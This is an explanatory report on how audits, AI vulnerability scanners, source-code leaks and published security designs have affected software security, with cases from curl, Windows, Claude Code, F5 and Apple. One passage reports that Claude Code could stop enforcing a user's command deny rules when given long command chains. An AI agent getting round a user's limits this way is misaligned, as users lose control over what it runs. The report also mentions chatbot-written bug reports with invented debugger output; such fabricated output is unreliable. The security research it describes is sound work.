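In 2016, the Open Crypto Audit Project reviewed OpenSSL 1.1.0 by hand and with fuzzers. The Core Infrastructure Initiative paid for the audit. It reported two flaws that might let an attacker run code, two that might let an attacker crash or overload a server, and several that were minor or hard to exploit. OpenSSL credits the audit team for only one of its published vulnerabilities, although people had reported 30 in the 1.1.0 series by the end of 2019. Some of those 30 may have entered the code after the audit.

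The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges audits for open-source projects, published another audit in 2019. It focused on a new encryption protocol and changes to the random number generator in OpenSSL 1.1.1. The auditors found two flaws that could have let attackers disrupt a server, and OpenSSL fixed both before the release. Sponsors can have auditors examine new code before anyone depends on it, rather than wait for volunteers who may not look until much later.

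Anderson's formula suggests that an audit helps most when a program has had little testing. Suppose auditors work for 400 hours, and each of those hours is equivalent to ten hours of ordinary testing. If the program has had 1,000 hours of testing, the audit raises the total to 5,000 and reduces the rate at which attackers find flaws by 80%. If it has had 100,000 hours, the same audit reduces the rate by only about 4%. This may be why the 2016 audit of OpenSSL found little, since people had already searched the code intensively for two years.

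An audit also goes out of date as developers change the code. Google's OSS-Fuzz service avoids this problem by running fuzzers on open-source projects continuously. Only 16 of OpenSSL's 177 vulnerability reports up to 2019 include the method of discovery. That method was fuzzing in all 16, and nine of them credit OSS-Fuzz. These reports can't show what share of all the flaws fuzzing found, because people who use a fuzzer may be more likely to mention their method.

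Serious flaws can survive both audits and testing. Orchard, a system for private payments in the cryptocurrency Zcash, contained one from its launch in 2022. According to Axiom, a formal verification company, the flaw survived four years of testing and audits before a security researcher found it with the help of an Anthropic model.

### AI-run audits of curl

curl has also had many audits. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, announced the results of its fifth external one. Over about a year, engineers from the security company AISLE had searched the code with AI tools, which led curl to publish 35 vulnerabilities. No other group or person had found as many. AISLE's staff also contributed several dozen changes to curl's code, so the project gained some help with repairs as well as a list of problems.

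In June, AISLE (2026) announced six vulnerabilities in curl, including the oldest ever reported in the project. The four earlier audits had almost certainly missed some of these flaws. All four had probably missed the oldest, as had years of fuzzing and volunteer review.

AI searches miss flaws too. On 11 May 2026, Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found one vulnerability in curl. AISLE reports that this prompted a wave of other searches, which eventually led to a release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record at the time. The October release fixed 22. Finding only one in May was therefore poor evidence that curl had few flaws left.

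In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) calls the most serious flaw fixed in October "one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time". During some uploads, curl could keep using memory after releasing it, which could let an attacker run their own code. Reviewers of Chromium OS also tended to miss this type of flaw. The curl flaw had reached users even though Stenberg considers curl one of the most closely examined programs in the world.

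### From worthless reports to too many useful ones

At first, AI was mainly a nuisance to curl's maintainers. Stenberg (2026), in *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, estimated that 30–70% of the reports they received were worthless AI-generated text, a problem that had not existed two years earlier. One report described a crash in a function that did not exist and included invented debugger output. Stenberg partly blamed curl's bug bounty, since anyone could ask a chatbot for a vulnerability with almost no effort and hope for a reward. The project closed the bounty programme around the start of February 2026.

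In the same talk, he said that curl had fixed more than 100 issues found by AI tools. Many of the people who sent worthless reports had copied a chatbot's answers, whereas AISLE had skilled staff to support its findings. The bounty had paid for outside scrutiny but made that scrutiny worse, because maintainers had to do the checking that reporters skipped.

The invented reports had almost stopped by spring. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all produced with some help from AI and usually accurate. By then the problem was the number of reports. The weekly email *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 24 October 2026) describes several days with about ten new reports each, compared with three or four a week a year earlier.

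In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each report takes hours to days to handle. At two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours, and curl has only one full-time employee. He listed 27 other projects with the same problem, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel.

The 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent to curl on 5 November show how much sorting even good reports need. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

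| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the claims, 91% described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Stenberg noted that curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure. The claim that was completely wrong came with a patch that would have created the vulnerability the claim described. Some of the other suggested patches were nearly right, but the maintainers more often had to write their own. Eleven of the problems were still unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

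Reviewing the results of a security scan can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each finding, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of fixing any flaws.

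Newer AI models have quickly increased the number of findings. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. Ticong's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects by late May. Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of these were of high or critical severity and described checking, reporting and patching them as the new bottleneck. At half an hour each, checking all 23,019 would take one person almost six years of full-time work.

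Maintainers wanted help with vulnerability reports before the surge in reports began. For *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (2024), Ayala, Tung and Garcia surveyed 80 maintainers whose projects had had vulnerabilities and interviewed 22 of them. Their most common requests included help with analysing and sorting reports, and money reserved for security.

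curl has asked volunteers to take on some of the sorting. Reports of minor flaws now appear in its public tracker, and Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invited anyone to comment on whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. But volunteers also add to the maintainers' work. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, because too many people were submitting AI-assisted changes that they did not seem to understand.

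### Proofs that need less human checking

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a particular property. A small program checks each step of the proof, so maintainers do not have to judge a long list of possible flaws. They still have to decide whether the property is the one they need.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs for 123 open-source libraries that OSS-Fuzz tests. OSS-Fuzz runs small test programs that feed input to part of a library. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write proofs for 239 of these programs. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.

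A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 18 billion billion eight-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years. While working on the proofs, Claude found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though OSS-Fuzz covered these libraries.

The proofs took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and about three for CompCert, a compiler. Part of the difference is that the seL4 and CompCert teams proved that their software behaves as its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that it won't crash.

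Anthropic's proofs also apply only to the parts of each library that the test programs use, in versions compiled for RISC-V processors and running one task at a time. Most phones and computers use other processors. Like fuzzing, the proofs leave out flaws that never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes tests of four ways to find such flaws with AI models, and the simplest worked best.

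Proofs can also miss flaws in the software around a verified program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the supporting code needed to run programs written in the language Lean. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified code. Symbolic Software says Cryspen rejected its fixes and accused it of acting in bad faith.

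Some projects combine payment with open participation. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a contest with financial rewards for proving that parts of the Rust programming language's standard library are free of certain errors. In the first year, contributors wrote 725 sets of checks for one verification tool and more than 50 proofs for another, almost entirely by hand, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. Automated tools can check much of this work, so a worthless entry should take up less of the organisers' time than a worthless report took up for curl's maintainers.

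### Who gets an audit and who publishes it

Comparing audited projects with unaudited ones would not show how much audits help, because sponsors do not choose projects at random. The Core Infrastructure Initiative chose OpenSSL after the Heartbleed vulnerability, and curl attracts auditors because billions of devices use it. A sponsor with more applicants than it can fund could get better evidence by choosing among them at random. A year later, it could search the audited and unaudited projects for vulnerabilities using the same method.

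Closed-source companies also buy audits but seldom publish the reports, and those they publish may be the most flattering. Ayala and colleagues cite a study in which some organisations asked outside testers to report the flaws they had found as less severe. An open-source project could make the same request, but anyone who doubted the result could examine the code. Outsiders can also audit an open project without its permission and publish what they find.

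Closed-source companies have more people to fix flaws. Stenberg listed the flaws that several companies fixed in spring 2026, including a near-record 167 at Microsoft and at least 450 at Oracle. But Google fixed 127 in its Chrome browser, up from 30, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Chrome is built mostly from open-source code and Firefox entirely so, but paid staff maintain both. The number of flaws they fixed suggests that curl's difficulties come more from a shortage of paid maintainers than from publishing its code.

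## What happened when proprietary source code leaked

A company's private source code sometimes leaks, through theft or by mistake. Each leak is a natural experiment, because researchers can compare what happened before and after the source became available. If secrecy was protecting the program, people should find more flaws in it after the leak, and attackers should exploit more of them. Anderson's model implies that a program tested only without access to its source should become about λ times easier to attack for a time.

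### What a convincing test would need

To measure how a leak affected the number of flaws reported, researchers would need to know when outsiders got the code. They would also need a similar product whose code stayed private, because reports can rise for other reasons. Suppose reports of flaws in a program rose from 10 a month before its code leaked to 30 a month afterwards. If reports about a rival program rose from 10 to 20 over the same period because search tools had improved, the leak probably accounts for only about half of the increase. Researchers would also have to check whether the finder of each new flaw used the leaked code, ideally by asking them, since they might have found it by testing the compiled program.

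Even a clear rise in reported flaws would not show that the leak did harm. The source code helps attackers, but it also helps people who report flaws to the maker, and each repair leaves attackers one fewer flaw to use. Attacks are better evidence of harm, but they are harder to trace to a leak. None of the best-known leaks meets all these conditions.

### New flaws within days

In February 2004, someone posted part of the source code of Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 on the internet. *Source Code Leak Raises Issues* (Cherry, 2004) described the leaked code as a small portion of the total, including parts of the Internet Explorer 5 browser. BetaNews' *First Exploit Surfaces from Leaked Windows Code* (2004) traced the leak to Mainsoft, a Microsoft partner that adapted Windows programs to run on Unix.

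Days later, on 15 February, SecurityTracker (2004) issued an alert about a flaw in Internet Explorer 5. A specially made image could let an attacker run code on the computer of anyone who opened it. The person who found the flaw claimed to have done so by reading the leaked code, named the file that contained it and published a working exploit.

Few flaws are so clearly linked to a leak. But according to eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web*, Microsoft replied that its own staff had already found this flaw and fixed it in the latest release, Internet Explorer 6 Service Pack 1. People who still used version 5 remained vulnerable, and until the leak their safety had depended on nobody else finding the flaw.

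The leak of Claude Code, a program that lets developers write and run software using Anthropic's AI models, had similarly quick results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally included a source map in a public release on 31 March 2026. A source map links a program's compressed code to the original source. This one gave readers access to about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, but not to the AI models themselves. Anthropic blamed human error and said that no customer data had leaked.

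Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026) describes how the security company started examining the code that evening and reported three vulnerabilities to Anthropic within hours. Automated analysis had produced more than 100 possible flaws, which the company narrowed to eight and then to the three it could demonstrate. Anthropic closed two of the reports without accepting them as vulnerabilities. It argued that one attack required access that already implied the ability to run code, and that the other used a feature working as designed. NVD's *CVE-2026-35022 Detail* marks one of the three as "Disputed" but also lists a critical severity score of 9.3 from VulnCheck. The number of vulnerabilities found after the leak therefore depends on whose assessment is used.

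Another company, Adversa AI, found that Claude Code could stop enforcing a user's ban on certain commands when it received a very long series of commands. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) called the flaw critical, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reported that researchers had found it by examining the leaked code. Anthropic's changelog lists a fix in the 1 April version, released one day after the leak, according to VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* (2026).

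These discoveries probably make secrecy look more useful than it was. Every user already had a compressed copy of the program in JavaScript, which a patient reader can follow. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that anyone who really wanted the code already had it. The leak added the original names, comments and file structure, which save time, but λ was probably already low.

People were also finding flaws in Claude Code before the leak. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that Check Point Research disclosed vulnerabilities under two CVE numbers in February 2026, one with a severity of 8.7. As a rough comparison with rival products, a researcher published 24 CVE entries for ten AI programming tools in December 2025, and Phoenix Security notes that every tool tested was vulnerable. So some of the flaws reported in April might have been found without the leak.

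The date of the leak is uncertain. InfoQ says that versions of Claude Code from 2025 reportedly also contained full source maps until Anthropic withdrew them. If so, some outsiders may have had earlier source code for months, and the rush of reports in April may have been caused more by publicity than by new access.

The leak also caused harm unrelated to flaws in the program. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) describes criminals who offered "unlocked" copies of Claude Code that contained malware. In an unrelated attack on the day of the leak, someone published malicious versions of axios, a library that Claude Code uses. A study that compared the number of infected users before and after 31 March could wrongly attribute the axios infections to the leak.

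### Flaws that outlasted the Windows leak

A month after the Windows leak, Fisher (2004), in *Leaked Code Still Could Bear Malicious Fruit*, reported that security experts had become more worried. They had expected people to find few flaws in a fragment of old code, but researchers who monitored underground forums said that attackers had found several unknown flaws and were keeping them for their own use. Thor Larholm of the security company Pivx Solutions expected most of the remaining discoveries to stay private. The experts gave no details that would let anyone verify the number of flaws.

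Many legitimate researchers refused to download the leaked code because they feared legal trouble with Microsoft. Unlike open-source code, leaked code mainly helps people willing to break the law. In Anderson's model, such a leak cuts the attackers' search time by a factor of λ but does nothing for most outside defenders. It should therefore do more harm than deliberately publishing the same code.

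Microsoft did not repair some of the flaws in the leaked code for many years. In 2026, an AI agent run by the security researcher Matt Suiche read parts of the Windows 2000 code and compared what it found with published CVE entries. Suiche (2026), in *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025*, an article written by the agent, lists four flaws that were in the code when it leaked:

| Part of Windows | Patch released | Time after the leak |
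|---|---|---|
| Network management service | December 2006 | 2 years 10 months |
| Support for old DOS programs | August 2013 | 9 years 6 months |
| Login system | January 2023 | 18 years 11 months |
| File system | March 2025 | 21 years 1 month |

The leaked code contained a clue to the flaw in the network management service. In March 1998, a programmer noted in a comment that a check on the length of incoming data had been removed. Only people with the source code could have read that comment. Microsoft did not release a patch until almost three years after the leak.

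Perhaps few people read these parts of the code, or those who did missed the flaws. Attackers may also have found them and kept quiet, as the experts feared in 2004. Attackers did exploit the file system flaw before Microsoft patched it, but Suiche gives no evidence that they learned of it from the leak.

Unlike readers in 2004, the agent could compare the code with two decades of published flaws. It still gave the file system flaw a confidence of only six out of ten and underestimated the damage the flaw could do. To assess the flaw in the support for DOS programs, the agent needed a file that was missing from the leak. Mateusz Jurczyk and Gynvael Coldwind had found that flaw by testing the compiled version of Windows, which, unlike the leaked source, was complete.

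Leaked source code clearly helped a researcher known as R00tkitSMM, who read code from a different version of the Windows kernel and reported two previously unknown flaws. Microsoft patched both in 2016. Attackers are known to have exploited one of them. The leak also helped defenders, though more than a decade after Microsoft wrote the code.

### Products that outsiders finally examined

In 2003, the source code of a Diebold voting machine appeared on the internet. Diebold's voting systems were in use in 37 US states. Officials had certified paperless voting machines like this one without publishing the analysis behind their decisions. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues examined almost 50,000 lines of the leaked code in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004) and first released their results in July 2003.

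They found serious mistakes in the design as well as the code. Voters could program their own smartcards to cast extra ballots or end the election early. The machines did not check who they were communicating with when they received ballot information or sent results, and they often used encryption incorrectly or not at all. Notes in the code showed that Diebold's engineers knew some parts needed improvement.

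Maryland and Ohio then commissioned independent reviews from three companies. The reviews supported the findings and showed that many of the problems remained in newer versions, including the machines Maryland had recently bought. One of the companies, RABA, carried out some of the attacks in a mock election, where its testers voted more than once and tricked voters into choosing the wrong candidates.

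Kohno and colleagues argued that outsiders could have discovered and carried out even their most serious attacks without the source code. If so, secrecy would have been poor protection against a determined attacker. However, this is easier to say after reading the code, and an outsider would first have had to obtain a machine or its smartcards. The leak's clearest effect was to let independent experts test claims that voters and officials had been accepting on trust.

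Researchers can also uncover a secret design without a leak. Police and other emergency services in many countries use a radio standard called TETRA. For decades, the European standards body ETSI disclosed TETRA's encryption methods only to organisations that signed confidentiality agreements. Researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted the methods from a radio and found several vulnerabilities. One cipher shortened its key internally, so an ordinary computer could try every remaining key. ETSI later published the ciphers.

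Anyone with a TETRA radio had a copy of the secret ciphers, which is the problem Kerckhoffs had warned armies about. Secrecy may have delayed attackers, but it also kept independent cryptographers from warning users about the short key. Intelligence agencies could have found the weakness earlier without telling anyone.

Banks had a similar experience with the cryptographic processors that protect cash machine PINs. Anderson wrote that these had existed for about 20 years and that some manuals were available online, but few people outside the payment industry took an interest in them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, which made the technology "largely ineffective" in Anderson's view.

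Some of the manuals were already public, so the banks had relied on people's lack of interest as much as on secrecy. This seems to have worked for two decades, at least judging by the attacks that became public. The same lack of interest let related flaws accumulate in equipment throughout the industry, so banks had to deal with many at once.

### Emergency repairs after a theft

Symantec's pcAnywhere let people control a computer remotely. Thieves stole its source code in 2006, along with code for several Norton security products, but Symantec confirmed the theft only in January 2012, after hackers threatened to publish the code. The company initially reassured customers that the stolen code was old. Rashid (2012) reported in *Symantec Warns pcAnywhere Users to Disable Tool Due to Source Code Theft* that Symantec then acknowledged a risk of new attacks on pcAnywhere, which had changed less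 than the Norton products since 2006.

On 23 January, Symantec advised users to disable pcAnywhere until it could release fixes. UPI's *Users warned to disable access software* (2012) was published with a warning that people with the source code had "an increased ability to identify vulnerabilities". Two days later, Zdrnja (2012), in *pcAnywhere users*, urged people to install a new patch for several flaws, the worst of which let an attacker run code remotely. As far as Zdrnja knew, the hackers had published only a list of file names. Boston University's *Security Issue with pcAnywhere* announced that the university would start blocking incoming connections to the program on 5 February.

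The thieves could have been searching the code for more than five years by then, while customers believed it was private. The case fits Hoepman and Jacobs's earlier argument that customers overestimate how much secrecy protects them. A leak's date can also mislead researchers, because a study that compared attacks before and after January 2012 would treat the years when the thieves already had the code as a period of secrecy.

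The American company F5 makes BIG-IP, which manages and protects network traffic for large organisations. In a regulatory filing, F5 disclosed that intruders had stolen parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about vulnerabilities the company was still working on. The Hacker News (2025) reported that F5 learned of the breach on 9 August 2025 but delayed the announcement at the request of the US Department of Justice. F5 told the public on 15 October. The intruders, reportedly linked to China, had been in F5's network for at least 12 months.

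The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the stolen material could help attackers find unknown flaws. According to teiss (2025), CISA gave government agencies until 22 October to install the latest patches and until 29 October to report on their equipment. F5 changed its passwords and the certificates used to verify its software. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5 said that two outside security companies had reviewed its code and release process, and that it had no evidence of tampering. It also planned to start a bug bounty, so the theft led F5 to seek more of the outside scrutiny that supporters of open source recommend.

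F5 disclosed 45 vulnerabilities that quarter, up from six the quarter before. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, took this as a sign that F5 was patching as many flaws as possible before the thieves could exploit them. F5 confirmed that its updates covered high-severity flaws described in the stolen files. The increase after the theft therefore reflects how fast F5 worked more than how many flaws outsiders had found.

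The thieves also took notes on unfixed flaws. Unit 42 pointed out that an attacker usually needs time to find a usable flaw in stolen code, and that such notes can shorten that work considerably. Because the thieves had both, no one could tell from later attacks how much the code alone had helped them.

One such attack became public in March 2026. The previous October, F5 had patched a flaw that it thought could only disrupt a device. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reported that the flaw also let attackers run code without logging in, and that some were already doing so. F5 raised the flaw's severity score to 9.8 from the 7.5 recorded in NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026).

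The October patch worked, so customers who installed it promptly may have avoided the attacks. F5 did not say when the exploitation began, and no public evidence connects it to the stolen files. The attackers might have found the flaw in those files or by comparing the October patch with the previous version.

### Microsoft's planning for exposed code

The SolarWinds attackers also got into Microsoft's network and viewed some of its source code. Microsoft responded that it did not rely on keeping its source code secret to protect its products, and that its security planning assumed attackers knew the code. It said its employees could read much of the code under an internal policy modelled on open-source development.

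Microsoft had taken a different position in the early 2000s. Fisher quoted Larholm as saying that the company was pursuing anyone who claimed to have the leaked Windows code. An antitrust settlement required Microsoft to tell competitors how its programs connected to others, except where disclosure might harm security. Anderson remarked that Microsoft was now, unsurprisingly, finding many more parts of its systems relevant to security than anyone had thought.

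These positions do not necessarily conflict, since Microsoft also had trade secrets to protect and may have changed its security planning in the meantime. But each suited the company's interests at the time, so neither is strong evidence about the effect of secrecy. Exposure can also be harmful even when a company plans for it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the symbols that Microsoft chooses to publish still helped an AI agent find flaws in Windows.

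### Old code and the leaks that nobody hears about

The cases fall into three groups by outcome, and each group has a different gap in the evidence.

| Main outcome | Cases | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders reported new flaws within days | Windows, Claude Code | How soon they would have found them without the leak |
| Outsiders exposed basic weaknesses in a product they had rarely examined | Diebold, TETRA, bank processors | Whether attackers already knew of them |
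| The maker rushed out repairs | pcAnywhere, F5 | How many attacks the repairs prevented |

The age of the code also affects what we can learn from a leak. BetaNews described the leaked Windows code as three and a half years old, while Fisher put it at more than ten. Both could be partly right, because Windows 2000 contained code from much earlier versions. If a maker replaces a fifth of the remaining leaked code each year, only about a third is left after five years, and flaws in the replaced code no longer help attackers against the current version. The remaining code can still be dangerous, as the Windows file system flaw showed 21 years after the leak.

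Famous leaks are also a biased sample. Suppose that source code leaks from 100 companies and outsiders then find serious flaws in ten of the products. If journalists report all ten of those leaks but only nine of the other 90, readers will hear about 19 leaks, more than half of which exposed serious flaws, although the true share is 10%. Famous leaks can also understate the danger, because thieves who steal code unnoticed and exploit it carefully may do great damage, and their attacks will never appear in a list of leaks.

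Accidental leaks like Claude Code's could provide a fairer sample. Researchers could search public software registries for every closed-source package that included a source map by mistake, whether or not it made the news. They could match each one with a similar package whose source stayed private and compare the flaws reported in both over the next year. Many of these programs would be in JavaScript, which is fairly easy to read even when compressed, so the study would probably underestimate the effect of a leak on compiled programs such as Windows.

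## What happened after companies published their security designs

Google, Apple and Intel have each published unusually detailed security designs. A design may only describe how a system should protect itself, whereas leaked source code gives outsiders a program to test. The three companies' experience helps show whether publication led outsiders to flaws, whether a known attack used the published details, whether others adopted the design, and whether the company revised it.

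### Google's BeyondCorp papers

In December 2009, Google detected an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. The campaign, which became known as Operation Aurora, had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). At the time, most companies relied on firewalls around their office networks. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014), the first of several papers, explained that an attacker who gets past the firewall can reach internal services fairly easily. Google decided to stop trusting its office network and moved its corporate applications to the internet.

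In the second BeyondCorp paper, Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) described the checks that replaced the firewall. Google keeps an inventory of its employees' computers and phones, and software uses it to give each device a trust level. For example, a device might need encrypted storage and the latest security patches to reach a high level. When an employee requests an application, a gateway checks the employee's identity and whether the device's trust level is high enough for that application. The gateway gives no extra trust to requests from a Google office. Someone who steals an employee's password therefore also needs an acceptable device.

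The paper contained some useful information for attackers. Osborn and colleagues acknowledged that some older services needed exceptions, and that Google had found that some services it thought it had shut down were still running. But they did not name these services and gave only examples of the rules for trusting a device, so an attacker could learn what kind of defenses to expect but not where to find a way around them.

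Nobody appears to have publicly reported finding a flaw in BeyondCorp by reading the papers. The revisions that Osborn and colleagues describe came from Google's own experience. The first version copied the old rules based on network location, and Google gradually replaced them as its data on devices improved. Typing errors in the inventory locked some devices out of services, so Google added automatic checks on new entries. It also gave every exception an owner and an expiry date.

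Publication had a clearer effect on other companies. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* encouraged businesses to read its four papers, and the security company Duo explained the design to its own customers in *Moving Beyond the Perimeter*. Both companies had products to sell, so these guides are evidence that the idea spread, but not that it made adopters safer.

### How later breaches involving Google happened

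In June 2025, attackers copied business contact details and notes from a Google database hosted by Salesforce, whose software stores customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes the campaign behind such thefts, in which callers posed as IT support staff and persuaded employees to connect a malicious app to their company's Salesforce data. An employee who does this from a work computer would probably pass BeyondCorp's checks, and the data were on Salesforce's system rather than Google's.

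In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens came from Drift, another company's application, which the account holders had connected to their email. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), written on Google's behalf, reports that the attackers had not compromised Workspace or Google itself.

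Another theft involved an employee. In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing confidential documents on AI chip technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said Ding copied thousands of internal documents into a notes app over 18 months, then uploaded them as PDFs to a personal computer. Checking the user and the device offers little protection against an employee who is allowed to open the documents.

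None of these methods required knowledge of BeyondCorp. The papers might lead an attacker to deceive employees rather than steal their passwords, but the Salesforce callers used the same method against many companies, so the papers probably made little difference to the callers.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too large or complex for an iPhone. Apple designed its servers to keep no user data after processing a request and to let only approved information leave in their logs. Before sending any data, the phone checks that the server is running only software that Apple has published.

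In October 2024, Apple released a security guide for Private Cloud Compute, along with the compiled software and the source code of key components. It also released a Virtual Research Environment, which lets people run the software on a Mac with an Apple processor. The Stack's *Apple opens up new AI private cloud for security researchers* reported that researchers could modify the software and test it with demonstration AI models. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* put the top reward for reporting a flaw at $1 million.

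Publishing security designs led to the discovery of at least one serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, describes how a Sentry researcher found the flaw using Apple's test environment. Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, identifies the researcher as Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj.

The flaw was in a program that downloads and unpacks other software when a PCC server starts. The program put each unpacked file in a temporary folder without checking the file's name. In a file's location, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a name containing enough of them could place the file elsewhere on the server. Selmanaj used the flaw to write files with full administrator rights and send the server's operating data to a computer he controlled.

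The published source code also showed that a function meant to check the downloaded software's settings was empty. Another check, which could have detected altered files, was optional. Because PCC is a hosted service, the flaw would probably have been much harder for Selmanaj to find without Apple's release.

The attack required the attacker to supply the server's start-up settings, which ordinary users cannot do. Apple's reward of $150,000 suggests that it considered the flaw serious but far from the worst possible. Sentry published its account on 31 July 2026, presumably after Apple had fixed the problem. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw, or other details Apple released, in a real attack.

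Outsiders cannot tell from published software whether a company's staff follow its procedures. Apple also commissioned an independent audit of the controls over its system for provisioning PCC, which examined whether those controls worked throughout the audit period. Other companies may have learned from Apple's design. Meta and Google announced private AI services with similar aims in 2025, but that does not show that they copied Apple.

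### Intel's SGX

Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a feature of some Intel processors that protects a program and its data inside an area called an enclave, which even the operating system should not be able to read. This could let a hospital analyse patient records on a rented server without trusting the server's owner. Intel documented SGX for software developers, and researchers could buy the processors and test them.

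Researchers found many ways to attack Intel SGX. Nilsson, Nikbakht Bideh and Brorsson (2020), in *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX*, sorted the attacks they knew of into seven categories and listed defences against each. A common difficulty is that an enclave shares the processor with software that may be hostile and may be able to infer secrets from side effects, such as which parts of memory the enclave uses.

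*SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) describes an attack that exploits how processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. By influencing these guesses, the researchers made enclaves reveal secrets through traces left in the processor. They also obtained keys from Intel's own enclaves that help prove to a remote user that an enclave is genuine. Intel released an update to the processor's internal instructions, which stopped the attack in the researchers' tests. The researchers also released a tool that finds vulnerable code in enclave programs.

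But new attacks followed. *SmashEx* (2021) and *SIGY* (2024) both exploit the way enclaves handle interruptions, such as those caused by errors. In 2023, researchers published AEX-Notify, a defence that lets an enclave respond to interruptions. This makes it harder for an attacker to run the enclave one instruction at a time and watch each step. One of the researchers, Jo Van Bulck, had published an attack on enclaves in 2017, so outside scrutiny also contributed to repairs.

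The repairs made SGX stronger against known attacks, but it is less clear that they made new attacks much harder to find. Many of the flaws are related because the enclave still depends on a computer that an attacker may control. Repairing one flaw does not remove that dependence, so Anderson's model fits SGX poorly.

Like a count of published vulnerabilities, a long list of attacks does not show that SGX is weaker than alternatives with secret designs. Publication helped customers understand which threats SGX could not stop, but it also gave attackers methods to use on computers without the latest updates. No well-documented criminal attack has used these methods, though a server's owner could spy on an enclave and leave its user little evidence.

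### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

By contrast, customers of Microsoft's online email service could not examine most of the systems that protected it. In May and June 2023, a group linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the breach and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

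When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The group had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. This key should have worked only for personal accounts, but another flaw made the email service accept it for company and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to almost any account on the service.

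Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced this type of key by hand at the time, but stopped that year after the process caused a major outage, and it had no automatic warning about old keys. The board found that other large cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. After Operation Aurora, for instance, Google began recording the tokens it issued wherever possible so that it could recognise forgeries. Google later linked the group behind the Microsoft breach to Aurora.

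The US State Department discovered the breach before Microsoft did. Its staff had created an alert using a detailed activity log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key, but by the end of the board's review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realised that it lacked evidence for a central part, but did not correct the statement publicly for six months.

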